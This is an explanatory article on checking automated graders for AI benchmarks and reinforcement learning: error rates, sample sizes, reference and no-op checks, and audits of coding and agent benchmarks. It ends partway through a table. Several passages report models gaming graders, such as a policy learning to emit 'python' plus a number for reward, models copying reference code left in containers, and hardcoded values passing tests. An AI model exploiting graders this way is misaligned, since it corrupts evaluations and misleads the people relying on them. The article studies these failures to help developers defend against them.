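# How to check an automated grader before trusting it

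## Automated graders and the two errors they make

An automated grader is a program or model that decides whether an AI system's output is correct, good or harmful. Developers use graders because having people read every output is too slow and expensive. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring in which no person directly judges whether each item is correct. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union wrote the paper for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

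Graders come in several kinds. A unit-test suite runs a program and compares what it does with what it should do. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, a proposed fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. A maths answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, gives the example of a checker that only compares characters and so rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the judge reads a customer-service agent's conversation about a refund and decides whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration.

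A safety classifier checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them and blocks any that contain, say, instructions for making a weapon. A reward function gives an output a numerical score for use in training. For the problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it might return 1 if the final answer is 79.637 and 0 otherwise. These kinds of grader overlap, since a test suite becomes a reward function when a developer trains a model on its results.

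A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, and its result is usually the share of tasks a model passes. In reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A faulty grader can distort these results badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to less restrictive software around the model. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from fixing the grading alone.

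### False accepts and false rejects

A grader makes a false accept when it passes a wrong output, and a false reject when it fails a correct one. The table gives invented results for one grader on 200 outputs.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 98 | 2 (false rejects) | 100 |
| Wrong outputs | 18 (false accepts) | 82 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of right outputs that the grader accepts, here 98/100 or 0.98. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, here 82/100 or 0.82. The Youden index, J, combines the two:

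J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.98 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.80

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as that of a grader that tosses a coin. A negative J means that the grader accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

Much of the literature calls a false accept a "false positive" and a false reject a "false negative". In safety work, "positive" often means the harmful output, which reverses the two terms. J is the same under either convention, which is one reason *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between model judges.

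The grader in the table is lenient. A strict grader with the opposite pattern of errors might accept 82 of the 100 right outputs and only 2 of the 100 wrong ones. Both graders give the correct verdict 180 times out of 200, an accuracy of 90%, and both have a J of 0.80, so you can't distinguish them by accuracy or J. Real graders also make one kind of error more often than the other. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker with 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, and a model judge with 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts.

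For a benchmark, the direction of the errors decides whether scores come out too high or too low. If a model truly solves a share x of the tasks, its expected score is

reported score = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x) = J · x + (1 − specificity)

For a model with true accuracy x, the lenient grader thus reports 0.8x + 0.18 and the strict one 0.8x + 0.02. A model that solves half the tasks scores 58% with the lenient grader and 42% with the strict one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge inflates scores below a certain true accuracy and deflates them above it, and they give a correction that uses human labels. That crossover is at 90% for the lenient grader, so it inflates nearly every model's score, and at 10% for the strict one.

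Grader errors distort comparisons between models less, provided that everyone uses the same grader. Collot and colleagues point out that the grader multiplies every true difference by J, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8 under either of the two graders. But this assumes that the grader errs equally often on every model, which may not be true. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found tasks in one of its benchmarks that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

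A filter usually receives far more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Suppose a safety classifier checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. With the lenient grader's error rates, it lets 18 harmful replies through and blocks 198 harmless ones. With the strict grader's rates, it lets 2 harmful replies through and blocks 1,782 harmless ones. The accuracies are no longer equal. The lenient classifier is about 98% accurate and the strict one about 82%, even though the lenient one misses nine times as many harmful replies. Which is preferable depends on how bad a missed harmful reply is compared with a needless refusal, which accuracy doesn't measure.

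Collot and colleagues found a milder case of this with two real judges and 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. One judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The other missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. A judge that flagged nothing would have been more accurate than either, at 92%.

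In a reward function, a false reject withholds reward from good work and a false accept rewards bad work. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted each kind of error in an otherwise correct grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader rejected right answers written in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and reached a similar final level of performance, but later. When the grader accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true success rate fell almost to zero. These errors were systematic, meaning they depended on a feature of the output that the policy could learn to produce or avoid. For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that whether the policy learns at all depends on the sign of J.

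### Exemplars and the four checks

To learn which errors a grader makes, someone has to run it on exemplars, which are outputs whose correct verdicts they already know. ModelScope, which publishes open-source software for building graders, describes the basic routine as running the grader on the exemplars, comparing its verdicts with the correct ones, studying the errors, refining the grader, and repeating. The four main ways of checking a grader differ in where the exemplars come from and in who or what confirms that their labels are correct.

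| Check | Where the exemplar comes from | Who or what says that it is right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution passes | The task's author supplies it with the task | The author, who presumes it right |
| Mutation testing | A tester plants a small fault in a correct program or output | The planted fault, which should make it wrong |
| Search for counterexamples | A person, program or model hunts for wrong outputs that the grader accepts | A stricter grader, a proof or a person |
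| Comparison with human labels | A tester samples it from real outputs | People who judge it independently of the grader |

Where the exemplars come from also limits which errors a check can reveal. A reference solution is correct, so it can reveal only a false reject. This is why testers often pair it with an empty attempt, which every sound grader must fail. Mutants (the copies with a planted fault) and counterexamples are wrong, so they can reveal only false accepts. A random sample of real outputs normally contains both right and wrong ones and is therefore the natural basis for estimating how often each error occurs in use.

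A failed check is also stronger evidence than a passed one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that, for ordinary outputs, failing a check is evidence that an answer is wrong, whereas passing means only that the check found none of the faults it covers. The same is true when testing a grader. A single confirmed counterexample proves that the grader makes false accepts, while a hundred rejected mutants prove only that it catches those particular mutants.

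### The argument for trust

Suppose a grader has given the correct verdict on every exemplar in some set. Getting from there to trust takes four premises.

1. The labels on the exemplars are correct.
2. The exemplars resemble the outputs that the grader will meet in use.
3. There are enough exemplars.
4. The outputs will not later drift toward the grader's errors.
5. Therefore, people can rely on the grader's verdicts.

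Each premise can fail while the others hold, and the later sections test them on real graders.

Wrong labels can make a good grader look bad or a bad one look good. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a perfect grader appears to make five mistakes, and one that makes the same five mistakes as the labellers appears perfect. Error rates of this size are not unusual. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on individual steps of maths solutions. They also describe an experiment meant to collect a model's wrong answers, in which 16.4% of the collected answers were right. These had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

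The outputs used to check a grader should resemble those it will grade, because sensitivity and specificity are averages over a particular mix of outputs. Medical statisticians call this problem spectrum bias: a diagnostic test that does well in one clinic may do worse in another with different patients. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one model judge working without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the right responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A check on easy problems alone would have made its false rejects look negligible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Collot and colleagues add that the examples should come from several models, since a judge may have biases specific to one of them.

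As for how many exemplars are enough, there is a simple formula for the case in which the grader makes no errors. Let p be its true error rate. If a tester draws n exemplars at random, the chance that the grader gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication and might conclude that it never happens. A hundred clean results still allow an error rate of about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean results, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

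The bound applies to whatever population the tester sampled, so each of the two errors needs its own count. If a grader correctly judges 95 right exemplars and 5 wrong ones, its false-reject rate is probably below about 3%. Its false-accept rate could be as high as 45% by the exact formula, because 5 wrong exemplars are too few for the shortcut. Dividing the exemplars by topic also shrinks each count and raises the bound. ModelScope advises at least 100 samples, with 20 or more in each category, but 20 correct judgments in a category still allow an error rate of about 14% there.

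The rule of three does not hold for exemplars picked by hand, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of a clean result only if each exemplar is an independent random draw from the outputs in question. Suppose a tenth of all wrong answers share a feature that fools the grader, and a tester who doesn't know about the feature writes 100 wrong answers without it. The grader will reject all 100, and the rule will put its false-accept rate below 3% when the true rate is 10%. If the 100 answers had been drawn at random, the chance of a clean result would have been about 1 in 38,000.

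Adding more test cases does not fix this. A thousand mutants of the same program mostly probe the same part of the grader. Running a fixed test suite repeatedly on one wrong program adds nothing, because, as Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes, a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests graders on generated answers, similarly notes that its false-accept rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. It is also possible to overestimate how often a grader fails. An attacker who finds 50 counterexamples has shown that the grader can fail, but because the attacker was looking for failures, the 50 are little evidence of how often ordinary outputs would cause one.

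Even a large random sample represents only the outputs being produced when it was drawn, and those change. People who want harmful replies will rephrase their requests until a filter lets one through, and new models write differently from old ones. The judge that did so badly on hard problems also became worse at catching wrong answers as the models producing them grew stronger, with its specificity falling from 0.68 to 0.17. Training puts more direct pressure on a grader, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Egashira and colleagues built one grader that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. They also saw training collapse under a grader whose false-accept rate started very low.

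This kind of drift does not always occur. Zhang trained a model on programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions, and these false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps. But Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during such training is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers that the grader accepts. The reward can rise because the policy is getting better at the task or because it is getting better at fooling the grader, so someone has to keep labelling its outputs by other means to tell which is happening.

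## Checking that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails

The first submissions to try on a grader are usually the reference solution and a no-op. The grader should accept the reference solution (also called the gold or oracle solution) and reject the no-op, which is an attempt that is empty or changes nothing. Both checks take little effort and need no new human labels.

The check is especially useful for tasks that no model solves, because they may be broken rather than hard. Reviewers of candidates for Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 difficult tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks, rejected about a third of the hardest ones as broken. In one task from GAIA2, a benchmark built on simulated phone apps, a helper program never triggered the events that the task depended on, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. The reference solution would have timed out too.

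### The procedure

Coding benchmarks run the check on each task roughly as follows.

1. Build the task's environment from scratch, usually as a container, which packages a program with all the software it needs.
2. Run the tests without any solution. The tests written for this task must fail, and tests of features that already worked must pass.
3. Start again from a clean copy, apply the reference solution and run the tests. All of them must pass.
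4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to expose tests whose results vary from run to run.
5. Repair or discard whatever did not behave.

Gold-passes filtering means keeping a task or a test only if the reference solution passes it. This can remove tasks even from a carefully vetted benchmark. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) started with the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which professional developers had already vetted, and dropped one because its reference fix did not pass when run.

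Step 4 takes many runs because a test can fail at random, for example from a tight time limit or an unseeded random number. A test that fails a tenth of the time has a 0.9² = 81% chance of passing twice in a row, and a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Rajan ran each comparison script twice on the reference fix and dropped any input whose result changed, which removes only the most erratic ones. Random verdicts are also easy to miss when reading the code. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated audit of 34 candidate tasks for Harbor-Index overlooked random grading in QCircuitBench, which human reviewers then found.

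When a tight time or memory limit is the cause, more runs only confirm the problem. Buchanan and colleagues instead raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, builds the check into its format. Each of its 89 tasks has an instruction, a container, a test suite and an oracle solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, includes an "oracle agent" that is not a model. It copies the folder with the reference solution into the container and runs the folder's script, and the tests then grade the result as they would grade a model's. Because only the oracle agent copies in that folder, a model under test should not find the answer in its container. FeatureBench mistakenly left an untouched copy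 of the reference code in its containers, and the stronger models copied it.

The no-op check runs the same tests on an untouched container. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write tasks in this format, lists three common ways the two checks go wrong. The no-op attempt may pass because the script never properly calls the tests, or because the tests don't fail when they should. The reference solution may fail because the surrounding software is broken, for instance by a missing library. It may also fail because the solution itself is wrong, which the guide calls the hardest of the three to fix.

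The no-op check catches a grader that accepts everything, but a grader that rejects everything will pass it. For instance, a container with a missing library may fail every submission. The oracle check catches this fault.

A task that works at release can also break later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to exploit it before release, but Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair, 12 of them because a software package, web page or online service had since changed. They had asked several language models to label the faults, but the cheaper models agreed poorly about which tasks had broken in this way. Rerunning the reference solutions identified these tasks, because each of the changes also broke the reference solution. They therefore built a command that rebuilds a task and reruns its reference solution whenever someone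 proposes a change.

When a benchmark has no runnable reference solution, broken tasks can go unnoticed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use. OSWorld had no automatic solver to rerun. The broken tasks lowered the best open-source agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

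The most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a mismatch between the tests and the instructions, found in 57% of the 28 tasks. Often the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. A reference solution can still easily pass such tests. According to Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* page, each contributor should supply the description, the solution and the tests together, so whoever wrote the solution knew what the tests would require.

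### What the two results establish

The oracle check shows that the grader accepts the reference solution, and the no-op check shows that it rejects an empty submission. These checks don't show how the grader will judge any other output, and a model's attempt is nearly always different from both.

A grader that accepts only submissions identical to the reference solution, character for character, will always pass the reference and fail an empty submission. But it will also fail a correct fix that names a variable "total" where the reference has "sum". This grader has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity close to 0.

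A second imaginary grader accepts everything except an empty submission. It also meets both conditions, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity close to 0. Both graders have a J near 0, and repeating the two checks will never reveal this.

Some real graders come close to the second one. Harbor-Index's reviewers found a task in CRUST-Bench that an agent could pass by writing in a fixed value, because the grader never checked that the computation had run. In Open-SWE-Traces, a public set of training data from NVIDIA, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the original developers had bundled into the same change. The reference passes those tests because it includes the unrelated work, and an empty patch (a set of code changes with nothing in it) fails because it lacks that work. A patch that includes the unrelated work can therefore earn full reward without fixing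 the reported bug.

KernelBench tests how well models write fast code for graphics processors, and its reference is the dependable and widely used PyTorch library. The benchmark ran submitted code on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues wrote further tests and estimated that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Checking that the reference passes could not have revealed this, because PyTorch handles the untested cases correctly.

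Passing both checks is therefore a minimum requirement for a grader. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich tells task authors to run the reference solution, and separately to write tests that accept other correct solutions and resist cheating.

### The agent that does nothing

Even a serious benchmark can fail the no-op check, and τ-bench failed it badly. τ-bench simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written rules and can change a database of bookings or orders. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and on some tasks it also checks for required text in the agent's replies.

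Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, see that the rule applies and refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, and the grader often requires no text. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers passed 35% of the airline tasks.

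Repeating each task made real agents look worse against the do-nothing agent. τ-bench's reliability measure counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all of k attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as k grows, while the do-nothing agent's stays at 38% because it does the same thing each time.

The database should not change in these tasks, but the agent still has to apply the rule and deal with the customer. The grader could not distinguish an agent that did so from one that ignored the customer altogether. This favors a passive model over one that tries to help and sometimes makes a mistake. An oracle check would not have exposed the problem, because τ-bench had reference solutions and they worked.

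Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of conditions for benchmarks that test agents. Its three parts cover whether success on a task requires the ability being tested, whether the grader's verdict indicates success, and how the developers report their results. Two of its items correspond to the checks described here. A benchmark should have an automatic solver that runs the reference solutions, and its developers should report the score of a trivial agent. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Six had something that could serve as a reference solver, but only GAIA included results for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

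Model judges can also fail the no-op check. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some questions have no answer, and their answer key is "N/A". The model judge accepted empty replies to these questions.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a benchmark of office and personal errands across 35 simulated services. A do-nothing agent, which sends one fixed, uninformative reply and makes no tool calls, passed 0 of 397 tasks. An attempt must satisfy every grader that applies to the task. Some graders inspect the database, and a model judge compares the agent's closing message with a reference reply, so a task that needs no change to the database still needs a correct answer. Every reference solution also uses at least three different tools, so doing nothing should not be the right behaviour for any task.

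A grader that fails an empty attempt can still pass other trivial ones. Zhu and colleagues also ran an agent on τ-bench that printed out all the data it could reach. It passed the same tasks as the do-nothing agent, plus those whose required text appeared somewhere in the output, for totals of 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail. Repairing only the tasks that an empty attempt passes would have left this agent able to pass the others. A score of zero for an empty attempt also doesn't show whether the grader rejects correct answers. Yang and colleagues report that some of their own checks still reject correct replies because of how the replies are worded.

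### Filtering tests that a language model wrote

Developers increasingly have language models write extra tests, often to make a known wrong answer fail. A natural safeguard is to keep only the tests that the reference solution passes (gold-passes filtering), and Rajan measured how well this works.

The experiment started from SWE-bench Verified tasks on which an attacking model appeared to have got a wrong patch past the tests. A scoring rule selected 11 of these tasks for repair. Three didn't need repair because the supposedly wrong patches were the reference fix, which left eight.

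For each wrong patch, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to fail it. A gate then put each test into the project's test file, applied the reference fix and ran the test. If the test failed, the gate discarded it and the model tried again. A model judge read the tests that passed and decided whether each would block the wrong patch it was written for. Rajan ran this procedure once without the gate and three times with it, changing the retry prompt in one of the gated runs and the number of judge votes in another. Rajan then ran every judged test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, to replace the judge's opinion with the actual results.

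In the main gated run, the model wrote 111 tests. Six raised an error or never ran, and 65 of the remaining 105 failed on the reference fix, a defect rate of 62%. To see why, Rajan examined six tests from the ungated run that had also failed on the reference fix, even though the judge had endorsed them, and found a definite bug in each. One asserted that a function called escape() decodes HTML characters, but it encodes them. Another passed the same argument to a function twice. If a developer added tests like these to a benchmark, even the reference solution would fail.

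The judge did not make up for the missing gate. Over the four runs, it claimed 92 times that a test blocked its target. Execution could confirm or refute 61 of these claims, and 30 of those 61 were wrong.

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Without the gate | With the gate (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the reference fix and failed the wrong patch, as claimed | 5 | 26 |
| Failed the reference fix | 14 | 0 |
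| Passed both patches | 0 | 16 |
| Claims that execution could settle | 19 | 42 |

With the gate, the share of correct claims rose from 26% (5 of 19) to 62% (26 of 42). The gate removes every test that fails the reference fix, so all 16 remaining errors were tests that passed both the right patch and the wrong one. The gate can't detect these because it never runs the tests on the wrong patch.

The gate may even encourage useless tests. A model that has to rewrite a test until the reference passes can succeed by making the test check less. Tests that passed both patches appeared only in the gated runs, which fits this explanation, but this is weak evidence because the gated runs also mostly targeted different wrong patches. A later run had overwritten the file that held the original patches, so 19 of the 20 patches in the gated runs were not the ones Rajan had verified.

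The same accident spoils the comparison of whole tasks. Without the gate, the judge reported that seven of the eight tasks were fully repaired, and execution confirmed one. With the gate, the judge reported five and execution confirmed two. With so few tasks and mismatched patches, the increase from one confirmed repair to two is weak evidence that the gate helps. But the gap between seven reported repairs and one confirmed repair is a clear reason to distrust the judge. The counts in the table are sounder because Rajan ran each of those tests on the patch it was written to block.

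Another 31 claims could not be settled, mostly because a test would not run. In the gated runs, 18 of the 26 unsettled claims concerned tests that the gate had let through to the judge even though they had raised an error or been skipped at the gate. Rajan recommends counting an error or a skipped check as a failure, because otherwise the filter keeps tests whose checks produced no result.

The better rule is to keep a test only if, when run, it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong fix. Rajan later applied this rule to 324 wrong fixes from public data used to train a coding agent. The model wrote a test that met both conditions for 290 of them.

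The ordinary no-op check applies the same rule, with the unrepaired program as the wrong patch. This patch is very easy to reject. Real wrong attempts are harder to reject because they change something, often nearly the right thing.

### When the reference solution is wrong or missing

This assumes that the reference solution is right, and sometimes it isn't. If the oracle check fails, the fault could be in the grader, the environment or the reference, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Buchanan and colleagues found several GAIA2 tasks where the reference solution was correct but the grader rejected it because the grader called a helper service under the wrong condition. A developer who assumed the grader was sound might have changed a correct solution or discarded the task.

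Discarding every test that the reference solution fails can also remove good tests. Rajan compared patches from a training set with the reference fixes and found 15 cases where the patch followed the written description of the bug more closely than the reference did. The reference could fail a test that faithfully follows such a description, and the filter would then discard the test and keep the faulty reference.

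The check is weakest for graders that compare an answer with the reference. BIRD asks models to turn questions into database queries, and its grader runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. A wrong reference query will still match itself, unless its results vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues put the share of wrong reference queries in BIRD at 11.65%. If a wrong reference always makes the grader reject the right answer, a perfect model would score about 88%. Submitting the key to an ordinary answer checker is also worth doing, but it tests only whether the program can extract and read the key, not whether the key is correct.

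Finding a wrong reference therefore takes evidence from outside the reference. The automated audit by Buchanan and colleagues missed a wrong reference answer in Lab-Bench, a set of biology questions, but human reviewers of the same tasks found it. Yang and colleagues had a second company examine several models' attempts at each MultiVerse task and explain every failure in writing, to separate models' mistakes from faults in the task. Whenever they changed a grader, they replayed the reference solutions to check that they still passed.

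Some references were correct at first but became outdated. Harbor-Index's reviewers found this problem in SkillsBench, where correct spreadsheets failed because the stored values were out of date. They changed the grader to recalculate the spreadsheets each time.

Harbor's oracle agent cannot check a task that comes without a reference solution, but something else can often stand in for one. MLE-bench takes its tasks from past machine-learning competitions, so a competitor's submission can serve as the reference. KernelBench can use the slower code that models have to improve on. MultiVerse's annotators guided an agent through each task, giving hints where needed, until they had a successful solution to record.

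An unsolved research problem may have no reference solution to submit. The developer can still check that an empty submission fails, which can catch a grader that gives credit for no work. But if every model then scores zero, the developer has no direct way to tell whether the problem is too hard or the grader would also reject a correct answer.

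## Correct answers that a grader wrongly rejects

A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct answers, such as a patch that fixes the same bug in a different function.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests written by language models reject correct patches. They collected 82,579 patches that many coding agents wrote for 619 coding tasks, and used each task's official tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. They then had agents write new test suites and ran each suite on the patches for its task. The suites by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the buggy program and accepted the reference fix on 59% of tasks, but they accepted every correct patch on only 29%. So on at least half of the tasks where a suite judged the buggy program and the reference fix correctly, it did not accept some other correct patch.

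### A varied set of correct exemplars

A tester can find out whether a grader wrongly rejects correct answers by running it on several that differ from the reference and from each other. These can be independent solutions, or versions of the reference rewritten in ways that provably keep it correct.

Independent solutions come from people or models who have read the task but not the tests or the reference. They differ in ways a tester might not think of. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 had different code from the developers' own fix, and some changed a different part of the program.

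The hard part is confirming that an independent solution is correct, because the label can't come from the grader being tested. Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if the official tests accept it, so their correct patches can't include any that those tests wrongly rejected. To find those, someone has to judge the rejected patches against the task description.

Rewrites avoid this labelling. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is hard to confirm that a path through a large network is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A program that returns two different distances has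 a bug, even if nobody knows the correct distance.

A tester can check for false rejects by rewriting a reference answer without changing its meaning. If the reference answer is right, the rewrite is too, and a grader that rejects it has made a false reject. Rewrites are easy to produce, but they stay close to the reference. For example, renaming a function throughout a patch gives another correct patch, but the fix still works the same way.

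*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) offers a good way to decide what to vary when writing correct answers to test a grader. Model judges listed everything a task's tests require and marked each requirement as stated in the task, settled by convention, or left open. For each open requirement, the judges then described a reasonable fix that would violate it. A tester can write such fixes and run the tests on them.

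### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Benchmarks built from real bug reports are prone to false rejects because their tests only had to confirm one developer's fix. A developer who fixes a bug usually submits the fix and some new tests together as a pull request, and the benchmark then uses those tests to grade every other fix for the same bug.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description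 never asked for. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the tasks is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears in the reference fix but not in the task description. A patch without a function of that name fails with an import error, however well it works. Renaming the function throughout the reference fix would have exposed the fault, because the fix would still work but would fail the tests.

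One task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes only one of the three problems that the original pull request fixed, but its tests cover all three. Models that correctly fixed only the described problem often failed. Independent solutions like these reveal the fault, but a rewrite of the reference solution would still fix all three problems and so pass.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. Faulty tests are one cause of failure, so this sample contains a higher share of faulty tasks than a random one would. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit gives no estimate for the 362 tasks it left out. Checking failures is still a sensible way to find false rejects, because every false reject is recorded as a failure.

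Overly strict tests can also favour models trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews.

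- **Agents.** AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests and studied failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times. A researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Engineers.** Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

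OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark. They leave out any faults that the filter missed, because neither review covered the 445 tasks it had let through.

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that agents can investigate the failed attempt after a false reject, but a missing test produces no error message.

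*swe bench pro is even worse*, a smaller audit posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, also found many lenient tests. These were the most common problem in the 100 random tasks it examined, but it also found tests that require a wrong answer. In a project called Flipt, the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of" until the developers corrected it. The benchmark took its tests from before the correction, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

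Models can pass some broken tasks. By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorization of the original fix could explain others.

For an estimate that doesn't start from failures, Aggarwal and Hu had two model judges read the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They counted a task as too strict only if both judges flagged it, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. Both judges also flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. But these known tasks were clear cases, and the fine ones all came from SWE-bench Verified, so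 the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks and their false-flag rate on SWE-bench Pro are unknown.

### Maths checkers and equivalent rewrites

Suppose the answer key has 1/2. The table shows how three simple checkers would judge five answers. The second and third remove a full stop from the end of the answer and convert the answer to a number. The third then accepts anything within 1% of the key.

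| Answer | Correct? | Same characters | Same exact value | Value within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1/2. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.5 | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2/4 | Depends on the question | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.501 | No | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

These checkers all accept the key itself, so submitting it would not distinguish them. The rewrites "1/2." and "0.5" show that the first checker is too strict. Only a wrong answer, 0.501, shows that the third is too lenient.

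Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Most of the changes preserve the meaning, so rejecting the result is a false reject. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, produce wrong answers. Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
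|---|---|---|
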